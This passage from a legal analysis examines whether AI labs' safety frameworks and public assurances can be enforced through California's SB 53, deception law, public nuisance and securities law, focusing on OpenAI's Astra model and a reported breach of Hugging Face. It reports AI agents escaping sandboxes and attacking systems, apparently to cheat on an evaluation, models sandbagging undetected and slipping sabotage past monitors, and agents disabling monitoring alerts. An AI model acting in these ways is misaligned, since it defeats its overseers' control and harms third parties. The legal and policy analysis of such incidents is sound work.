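The *Preparedness Framework* is much stricter about its top level, "Critical". A model reaches that level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The framework instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

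On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new, stricter security controls and let the rest continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

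OpenAI could argue that the instruction to halt did not yet apply because it only suspected that Astra was Critical. That argument doesn't address the framework's separate requirement for extra safeguards during development of models "forecasted to reach" that level. OpenAI could also argue that the halt lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards, and it announced stricter controls the same day. The framework does not define a standard for Critical safeguards or require an outsider to approve one, so OpenAI can end a halt by writing the standard itself.

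The period just after 7 August is the hardest to reconcile with the text. On 18 August, OpenAI said that over the previous weeks it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. Some Astra training and evaluations already met them, while many other workloads were still paused. The rule most naturally means that OpenAI should finish specifying the standard before resuming development. Whether it did so depends on what its internal documents contained on each date, and the Attorney General could ask to see those documents.

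In the framework, OpenAI also said it "expected" to update the document before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on 18 August. When OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, its *Path to Astra* (2026) still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version. Because OpenAI had stated only an expectation, missing the update is unlikely to be a violation.

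OpenAI restarted a large training run on 28 August and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Before a release, the framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal safety group advises on whether the safeguards meet this test, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. In the 1 September post, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards met the test.

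The post gives some of the evidence. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of whether the models would break into surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task, Sol attempted a break-in 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI also uses filters, monitoring and other protections, so the 8.5 percent of requests that Astra did not refuse might still fail in normal use. But the framework sets no pass mark for any of these figures, which makes it very hard for an outsider to show that the safeguards were insufficient.

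OpenAI reported in the system card that when testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection and could sometimes get sabotage past the company's monitors. This raises a more specific compliance question because the framework lists the ability to undermine safeguards as a research category. If a model with High or Critical capabilities has that ability, the framework's suggested response is to make the case for the model's safeguards robust to it.

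OpenAI answers that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors, and that Astra breaks security rules less often than Sol. It regards Astra's alignment as the main protection. That argument is reasonable, but it relies more heavily on the tests of Astra's behaviour, which OpenAI acknowledges are less informative if the model can tell it is being evaluated.

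GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model, has the same Critical rating, so the framework's conditions apply to it too.

### Which of OpenAI's documents is binding?

SB 53 may not make the order to halt enforceable. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The new document's top cyber tier describes the same capabilities as the first document's "Critical" level, in almost the same words, but does not instruct OpenAI to halt development. It says that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and may approve a model for continued development and internal use if the remaining risk is acceptable.

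The Attorney General could argue that the *Preparedness Framework* is also binding. SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, which are documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the *Preparedness Framework* fits that definition. When announcing the newer document, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document also says that the two together describe the company's practices, and it refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how OpenAI decides on releases.

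OpenAI has a good reply. SB 53 requires "a" framework, and the company has clearly identified which one it means. It describes the *Preparedness Framework* as including practices that go beyond the law. This older document also concerns larger disasters, with thousands of deaths or serious injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A court that treated every internal safety policy as binding would give labs a reason to publish fewer of them. OpenAI's argument seems slightly stronger. If it is right, a lab can keep its strictest promises outside the law's compliance rule by putting them in a separate document.

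The ban on false statements covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, so a developer cannot as easily keep its statements about those promises outside the law. If OpenAI had known that Astra's safeguards were inadequate when it called them sufficient, it could be liable regardless of which framework it was applying. The Attorney General would have to prove that the statement was materially false or misleading, and OpenAI could rely on the good-faith exception.

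### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to require labs to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

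The Hugging Face breach in July shows why the current law may be too narrow. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Losing control of a model counts as such an incident only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that risk is defined by the same high thresholds for deaths and damage.

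The breach would more plausibly fit another category, a model using deception to get around its developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's models escaped through a security flaw, reportedly to find information to help them cheat on an evaluation. The Attorney General could call that deceptive, but OpenAI could reply that breaking out of a test environment is different from deceiving the company that runs it.

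Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that OpenAI's proposal could create a "moat" by imposing costs that smaller rivals can't afford. OpenAI made a similar argument against state rules in 2025. The objection is weaker if the new duties apply only to companies above SB 53's revenue threshold. OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. That cost grows with a company's use of its models, so it would not burden small companies disproportionately, although the cost of specialist staff and software might.

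The proposal would also make OpenAI's promises harder to withdraw. At present the company can stop monitoring its training runs and amend its framework to match. If the legislature made monitoring compulsory, the company would have to keep doing it regardless of what its framework said. But a weak system that rarely detected anything might satisfy a law that defined monitoring loosely.

### New York's RAISE Act

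In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill than SB 53, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It would have banned large developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if they had made no safety promises. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

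Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments brought it much closer to California's law by removing the ban on unreasonably risky releases and adopting the $500 million revenue threshold. Under the amended act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

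New York's version is still tougher in some ways. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, with the power to make rules and charge them fees. California has no equivalent specialist regulator. A permanent office with enough expert staff could compare what labs promise and clarify requirements before a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex arises.

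### Can federal law override the states?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts, or overrides, it. A federal statute could therefore remove the duty to follow a published framework, either by setting national rules or by forbidding states to make their own. Newsom presented the law as a model for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

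In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump's executive order of December 2025, which also led to the FTC's proposal on AI accuracy, told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told officials to draft a federal law that would override many of those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that a particular law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

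It would be hard to argue that SB 53 directly conflicts with federal law. Developers may redact anything that federal law requires them to withhold, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. California can also accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal rules are at least as strict. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal rules would also violate SB 53.

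The law was still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI asked California to extend it. At the end of September, the California Attorney General's office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws while it investigated the Hugging Face breach. If Congress does override state AI laws, the effect will depend heavily on the wording. A statute aimed only at laws written for AI could end the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act but leave the states' general laws against deceptive business practices in place.

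## Can deception law enforce a lab's voluntary safety promises?

California can sue a lab over its safety statements without relying on SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older state laws, alleging that the company had misled the public about how closely it controlled its models during testing. Much of what labs say about these controls is voluntary. In the US, the best evidence that a voluntary promise can bind a company comes from privacy law.

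### How privacy policies became enforceable

In the 1990s no general US law made websites publish a privacy policy, but many did so to reassure visitors. GeoCities, which hosted free personal web pages, told people who signed up that it would not share optional details such as their income without permission. The FTC alleged that the company had shared them anyway, and GeoCities settled in 1998, in the agency's first internet privacy case. The FTC did not need a privacy statute because it treated the broken promise as an ordinary deceptive claim.

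Gateway Learning, which sold the reading course Hooked on Phonics, tried to escape a privacy promise by rewriting it. Its policy said it would not rent out customers' information without their consent. In 2003 it began renting it out without consent, then changed the policy to allow this and applied the new version to information it already held. The FTC charged Gateway with deception for breaking the old policy and with an unfair practice for applying the new one retroactively. In 2004 Gateway agreed to give up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and to get customers' consent before making similar retroactive changes.

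The Gateway case is less useful than it looks against a lab that loosens its safety framework. Gateway's customers had handed over their information under the old promise and could not take it back, but a chatbot subscriber who dislikes a lab's new framework can cancel. The closest parallel is probably a business that paid for a year's access because of a safety commitment that the lab dropped three months later.

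Facebook's case shows how much a consent order can add to enforcement. In 2011 the FTC accused the company of making public some information that users had set as private. Facebook paid nothing then, but it signed an order that became final in 2012. When the FTC later accused it of breaking the order, Facebook agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion and create a privacy committee on its board.

*The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), by the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, argues that these settlements came to work like case law. Companies' lawyers studied them for guidance, and the FTC gradually moved from enforcing particular promises to expecting reasonable practices in general. Enforcement of safety promises could develop in the same way. But hardly any of the privacy cases reached a judge, and the FTC's reversal over Rytr shows that a later commission can discard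 a settlement it dislikes.

### Nike's factories and Uber's background checks

Most safety promises concern what a lab does in-house, so they resemble Nike's statements about its suppliers' factories more than a privacy policy, which concerns the customer's own data. In the 1990s critics accused Nike of profiting from sweatshops. Nike replied, in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university presidents, that its suppliers obeyed local wage laws and protected workers from abuse. Marc Kasky, a Californian, alleged that these statements were false and sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Nike argued that its statements were part of a public debate, and the Constitution protects such speech much more strongly than advertising.

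In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that Nike's statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech, so the state could punish them if they were misleading. The majority reasoned that Nike had made factual statements about its own operations to likely customers to protect its sales. The court did not decide whether the statements were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without a ruling, and Nike settled for $1.5 million.

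That reasoning applies well to a lab's blog post about its test environment, even if the lab wrote the post to answer critics. It would not cover an executive's essay on the future of AI, and a technical paper for other researchers falls somewhere in between. OpenAI could still argue that *Kasky* misread the Constitution, since the US Supreme Court has never settled the point.

Courts must also separate slogans from factual claims. In *L.A. Taxi Cooperative v. Uber* (2015), a federal judge in San Francisco treated "going the distance to put people first" as puffery. But the taxi companies could sue over "safest ride on the road" and "strictest safety standards possible", because readers could conclude that an Uber ride was measurably safer than a taxi ride. The companies alleged that Uber rides were not safer, partly because Uber did not check its drivers' fingerprints. The judge dismissed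 the claims that relied on remarks by Uber's spokespeople to journalists, treating those remarks as part of news coverage.

The district attorneys of San Francisco and Los Angeles also sued Uber over its background-check claims. Uber settled in 2016, paying $10 million and agreeing to pay $15 million more if it did not comply. The settlement restricted how Uber described its checks but did not require Uber to fingerprint drivers.

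Under the standard in *L.A. Taxi*, "we take safety seriously" is puffery, while "we monitor every training run" is a factual claim. A lab that calls its safeguards "industry-leading" is comparing them with its rivals' and may have to support that comparison with evidence.

### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, officials from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed at the White House to eight principles for managing AI risks. Newspapers and advocacy groups called the commitments voluntary. The law firm Kelley Drye argued that the FTC could enforce them as it had enforced privacy policies, and that states could do the same under their own, nearly identical laws. It thought some commitments were enforceable immediately, including those to test models internally and externally for listed risks and to report the models' capabilities and limits to users.

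Kelley Drye's main precedents are cases against companies that falsely said they complied with Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the US. Those claims were easy to check because a company either had a current certification or did not. A commitment to outside testing of a model is harder to judge. A lab that released a model without any would clearly break it, but one that gave a contractor two days with the model could say it had complied. The firm concedes that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" give companies leeway, although the FTC judges statements by their overall impression.

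The commitments also had limits that a lab could use in its defence. Those that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any released by mid-2023. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues, so a lab could argue that SB 53 or the EU's AI Act has ended them. The argument that the commitments are enforceable is plausible but untested, since the FTC has brought no public case over them.

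### What California alleges

Bonta's suit is the first serious test of applying deception law to a frontier lab's internal safety practices. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and public nuisance law, and names the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees as defendants. None of its allegations has gone to trial.

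California alleges that hundreds of AI agents, running on experimental OpenAI models, got out of the company's research environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Lecher (2026), in *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, puts the number at 700. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

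According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, in sandboxes strong enough to prevent a breakout. Yet for weeks before the attack, it allegedly "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computers. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

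The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked databases of widely used code and foreign government databases holding health information, and obtained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. California Attorney General Bonta says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

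The figure of 80 is hard to interpret because the state's summary doesn't give the number of test runs or define a loss of control. Eighty brief escapes in ten million runs would be consistent with fairly good containment. When OpenAI learned of the escapes matters more than how many there were. If it already knew of many when it told the public that its testing was under control, the state has a strong argument that those statements were misleading. Escapes that it found only by searching old logs after July would be better evidence of poor monitoring than of deception.

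Bonta wants civil penalties, a court order changing how OpenAI works and, by Boone's account, the profits from the allegedly risky practices. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major lab has identified. Pusateri added that since the attack OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other labs' failures could help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, but they are no defence to a claim that it misdescribed its own testing.

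### Are the assurances specific enough?

Much depends on OpenAI's exact words, which the state's summary paraphrases. "Appropriate safeguards" is close to an opinion, while "constant oversight", if OpenAI said anything that definite, is a factual claim about its own operations.

| Alleged assurance | What the state says happened | OpenAI's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI oversaw its testing constantly | It heard of the attack from the victim, days later | Monitoring can exist and still miss something |
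| Its sandboxes could contain the models | Hundreds of agents reached the internet | It never promised that a sandbox was unbreakable |
| It applied safeguards throughout development | It removed safeguards from models during tests | Testers must remove them to measure what a model can do |
| It followed its own policies | It did not | The policies allowed what it did |

OpenAI's answer on removed safeguards is fair but incomplete, because researchers learn little about whether a model can carry out a cyberattack if the model refuses to try. But a lab that removes one safeguard depends more on the others, so readers would have had good reason to take its statements about sandboxes literally.

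OpenAI disclosed on 18 August that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run. That disclosure may be the state's best evidence on monitoring. If the company had previously told the public that it monitored every run, the disclosure would prove that statement false.

The "universal monitoring" claim of 7 August can't have misled anyone about a July attack, but OpenAI may have to defend it separately. The complaint cites a report that OpenAI made in early October, according to Boone, that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents did this to Astra's monitoring after 7 August, OpenAI would have to explain why it called the monitoring "universal".

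A company does not deceive anyone merely by breaking a policy it never published. The state must therefore connect each broken internal rule to something OpenAI told the public, such as a statement that it followed its *Preparedness Framework*.

### Would customers have cared?

OpenAI can argue that its statements were not material because its testing did not affect the product people bought. The complaint itself states that the company puts safeguards in its released models. A subscriber who wanted help with a spreadsheet got the same help whether or not an experimental model had escaped from a laboratory.

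California law is fairly receptive to customers who care how a company makes its product. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), buyers sued over locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the state's Supreme Court let their case proceed because origin matters to some people. Those buyers, however, had seen the label on the package. OpenAI's statements about sandboxes were not on any package, and some of the people who read them were researchers and officials who were not choosing a chatbot.

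Business customers give the state a better argument. A company that lets OpenAI's agents work inside its network, using its passwords, has an obvious interest in whether OpenAI can control similar agents. Evidence that such customers asked about containment before signing, or cancelled after OpenAI's 21 July disclosure of the attack, would help prove materiality. A survey of ordinary subscribers could also help, although people readily tell pollsters they care about safety and then choose a product on price.

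### Were readers likely to be deceived?

In a UCL case brought as a public prosecutor, Bonta has to prove only that members of the public were likely to be deceived. He does not have to prove that any particular customer read a statement, believed it or lost money, so he avoids the obstacle that defeated the Tesla buyers' class action.

OpenAI's best defence may be its own warnings about AI. The state alleges that the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and a reader who took those warnings seriously would not have thought that testing was free of risk. But a general warning does not correct a specific reassurance, because a reader could reasonably believe both that advanced models are dangerous and that OpenAI kept them in a secure environment under constant watch. The warnings may even have made the reassurance more important to that reader.

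The UCL allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties for misleading information about pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The violations included individual brochures and other communications, but the court removed penalties for sales conversations because the state had not proved what was said in them. If a court found 12 OpenAI posts misleading, the maximum penalty would be $30,000 if it counted each post as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million readers. Judges have wide discretion to set a lower sum.

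Other states could bring similar cases. In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the attack.

### How SB 53 could enter the case

The complaint's title page cites the UCL and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter because, under the UCL's "unlawful" branch, a breach of almost any other law can count as unfair competition. If OpenAI violated the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, the state could treat the breach as a UCL violation and ask for an injunction, which SB 53 does not specifically provide.

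This would also let the state avoid some difficulties of a deception claim. The state would need to show only that OpenAI was required to follow the framework and failed to, without showing that customers cared about it or were likely to be misled by it. The two sides would then argue over which of OpenAI's documents is its legal framework, and whether that framework's rules applied to a test.

The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). But a company can break its safety framework without causing a reportable incident, so this does not rule out a claim that the company failed to comply with it.

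Private plaintiffs might try to enforce SB 53 through California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the California Supreme Court let customers base a UCL claim on a federal banking statute that gave them no right to sue. A lab would answer that only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and that legislators did not intend private plaintiffs to enforce it indirectly.

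### What public nuisance adds

OpenAI could not satisfy a nuisance ruling just by describing its testing more modestly. In California, a public nuisance is something that harms health or interferes with people's use of property or enjoyment of life, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. A court can order the responsible party to end (or "abate") the harmful condition, regardless of what it has said in public.

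The state argues that poorly contained testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the complaint raises the prospect of rogue agents interfering with power grids, hospitals and financial institutions. So far the known victims are particular organizations, each of which could sue for its own losses. To prove a public nuisance, the state must show a continuing danger to many people at once, and evidence of 80 losses of control would help more with this than with proving deception.

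In a 2025 case in Hawaii, OpenAI defended itself against a nuisance claim by arguing that nuisance law does "not apply to potential and abstract harm" from the use of a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Some courts have been sympathetic to that argument. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because the company did not control the drugs after selling them.

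The argument is weaker in the California case. OpenAI had not sold the models that attacked Hugging Face and was running them on its own systems for its own research. Although the harm to power grids is still hypothetical, the escapes and the attack actually happened.

California's courts have also been more willing than Oklahoma's to find a nuisance, and they have treated marketing as part of one. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. Selling the paint or failing to warn about it would not have been enough to make them liable. The companies later settled for $305 million. OpenAI's assurances could play a similar but smaller part, as evidence that it knew of the danger and encouraged people to think it was under control.

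The hardest question for the judge would be what to order, because no statute defines a safe sandbox. A judge could order OpenAI to do what it has said it is already doing: isolate its sandboxes further, restrict internet access and use more computing power to monitor models' reasoning. OpenAI would struggle to call these measures impractical, but it could object that the order would lock it into methods that researchers may need to change within months.

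### A suit built on warnings

Four days before California sued, the non-profits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same court. They also rely on the UCL and nuisance law, but they go much further than California by asking for an order barring the companies from developing more advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

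The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint relies on what the companies' leaders have said about AI's dangers. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will probably "lead to the end of the world" and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". It cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity" and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to summoning a demon. It also lists actual incidents, including an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, and a case in which Claude bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

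A court can treat an executive's words as evidence against the company. These statements show that the companies foresaw serious harm, but they are much weaker evidence of how likely that harm is. Amodei's 25 percent is a personal estimate of how the whole future of AI will go, much of which one company's training run would not change. Musk's comparison is a figure of speech. The incidents are better evidence for a court asked to stop an industry, although a false police tip and a bypassed paywall are far less serious than a global catastrophe.

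The two suits are in tension. The non-profits portray the companies as frank about the danger, while California portrays OpenAI as falsely reassuring. OpenAI could cite the quotations in the non-profits' complaint to show that nobody was deceived. The suits are compatible only because a company can be candid about AI in general while misleading people about its own laboratory.

Unlike the Attorney General, the non-profits also have to show that they are entitled to sue. Kasky sued Nike without claiming to have lost anything himself. California's voters ended such suits in 2004 with Proposition 64, which limits private UCL claims to plaintiffs who have lost money or property through the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this test if it diverts staff time or other resources to counter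 a practice that threatens its mission, though spending on the lawsuit itself does not count.

That decision helps Heat Initiative, which works on children's online safety, if the group had to move staff from other projects to deal with rogue agents. It less clearly helps the Alliance for Secure AI, because the companies could argue that a group founded to campaign on AI safety was doing its normal work and diverted no resources.

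### Asking a court to make OpenAI keep its word

The Hawaii case came closest to asking a court to enforce a lab's promises directly. Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar who lives in Hawaii, asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures it had called for. Hunt writes in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that these measures include the plan in OpenAI's essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond" and a commitment to spend 20 percent of the company's resources on alignment and safety research.

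The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii granted OpenAI's motion to dismiss *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) on 17 September 2025. Hunt, who had no lawyer, had not claimed deception. Hunt argued that expertise in AI safety was enough of a personal stake to sue, but the court found no standing, according to Midpage's case summary, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The court permanently dismissed a claim based on the state's duty to protect public resources, but allowed Hunt to rewrite the public nuisance claim and three product claims. Hunt filed a new complaint, and the judge told OpenAI to respond to a motion for a restraining order, as Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reported in October.

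The 20 percent pledge has since appeared in suits by plaintiffs without that standing problem. On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI, alleging mainly that it made unfounded claims of safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states count an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research among the measures OpenAI used to look safe. The states also object to OpenAI's largely abandoned non-profit status and the age ratings of its app. Iowa's complaint has a separate count about testing autonomous agents.

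The computing pledge is unusually easy to measure, but it was smaller than Hunt's version. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. The pledge covered a share of what OpenAI had in 2023, not computing power it acquired later. If its total has since grown tenfold, the pledge amounts to 2 percent of what it has now. The four-year period also runs until July 2027.

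In 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the computing power, so the states could argue that it abandoned the plan early or never meant to carry it out. OpenAI could answer that other teams' safety research counts toward the promise. Its internal records should show how much computing power it used and for what, which makes this promise easier to test than one about "appropriate safeguards". But it is harder to believe that many people chose ChatGPT because of this promise.

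Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued over its founding promise, alleging that it had broken a charitable trust by abandoning its non-profit mission. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, told the jury that Musk had given his money without conditions, so he had no trust to enforce. OpenAI and Microsoft could have had to pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

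On 18 May 2026, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to Fortune (2026). The jury therefore never ruled on whether there was a trust. Musk had three years to sue from when he knew or should have known of the alleged breach. He argued that the breach was not complete until Microsoft's investment in 2023, while OpenAI pointed out that it had set up its for-profit arm in 2019. The judge had twice refused to end the case over the deadline, leaving the dates to the jury, the Daily Journal reports.

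A lab that weakens a promise in several public steps could also argue that the plaintiff sued too late. Each announcement gives potential plaintiffs notice of a change, and a jury may decide that the limitations period began with the first one. UCL plaintiffs have four years to sue, so a claim over a broken White House commitment could already be close to its deadline if the breach came soon after July 2023.

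California may be able to enforce one set of OpenAI's promises without proving deception. When Attorney General Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The state would have to show that OpenAI broke the agreement, but not that any customer had heard of it. OpenAI made those commitments because it needed the state's consent to restructure, and few plaintiffs control an approval that a company needs.

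### Injury suits and the Model Spec

People who say a chatbot harmed them can use a lab's documents without claiming that the documents misled them. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, rely partly on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. They allege that OpenAI once had ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, but in its 2024 rules instructed it to keep such conversations going. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content but never ended a conversation.

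The parents do not need to show that Adam or his family had read the Model Spec, because they use it as evidence of how OpenAI designed ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help and that he broke the company's terms of use. It could also argue that keeping a suicidal person talking is better than refusing to answer. Some crisis counsellors would accept that argument for a human listener.

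A lab's rules can hurt its defence whether or not its model follows them. The parents can attack a Model Spec rule as a dangerous design if ChatGPT followed it, or argue that OpenAI failed to meet its own standard if ChatGPT didn't. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), California's Supreme Court held that a jury may consider an organization's safety rules as evidence of what reasonable care requires, although breaking a rule is not automatically negligence.

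Bernard and Hendrix count about a dozen earlier suits against OpenAI by the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners, plus four more filed on 14 October. California's courts have combined many of them into one proceeding. Some plaintiffs may be able to use an older rule that anyone who volunteers to protect others must take reasonable care if people rely on that protection. A parent who let a child use ChatGPT because OpenAI said it kept teenagers "safe by default" could argue that OpenAI had taken on this duty. Unlike most readers of a safety framework, that parent would have relied on a promise about the same harm that followed.

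## What does a lab owe investors for its statements about safety?

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company had sold them at $83, and they opened at $111.50, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. Before selling shares to the public, a US company must file a registration statement that describes its business and risks. The company is liable for material errors in it, even if they were honest mistakes. Anthropic's filing discusses its safety framework and how its models behave, so this liability now covers some of its statements about safety.

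### Two routes for investors

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the registration statement, whose main part is the prospectus. Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made under a 1934 statute, covers false statements made anywhere, including in a system card or interview, if they are likely to influence people trading the shares.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
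|---|---|---|
| Fault | None needed against the company | Intent to deceive, or extreme recklessness |
| Reliance | Generally not needed | Needed, but courts presume it for widely traded shares |
| Who may sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | People who bought or sold the shares and lost money because of the falsehood |
| Loss | Measured from the offering price at most; the company can subtract any fall it proves had another cause | The investor must prove that the falsehood caused the loss |

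Under both rules, investors can usually sue without having read the statement. The Tesla buyers lost their class action because each of them might have seen different claims. Investors avoid that problem because the Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the price of a widely traded share reflects what the company has told the public. A shareholder can therefore sue over a false sentence on page 90 of a system card more easily than a subscriber can. Investors in an unlisted lab can also use Rule 10b-5, but they normally have to show that they relied on the statement themselves.

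Directors and underwriters, the banks that sell the shares, can also be liable under Section 11, but they have a defence if they investigated reasonably. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's prospectus named 22 underwriters. Each bank had a financial reason to check what Anthropic said about safety, and most model cards get less outside checking than that.

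Section 11 is strict, but it limits what investors can recover. Suppose a false statement came to light and the shares were worth $60 when investors sued. Someone who paid the $83 offering price could claim up to $23, and so could someone who paid $111.50. The second buyer would have to prove fraud under Rule 10b-5 to recover more. Investors who still hold their shares have no Section 11 damages while the shares are worth more than $83.

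### Forecasts in a first offering

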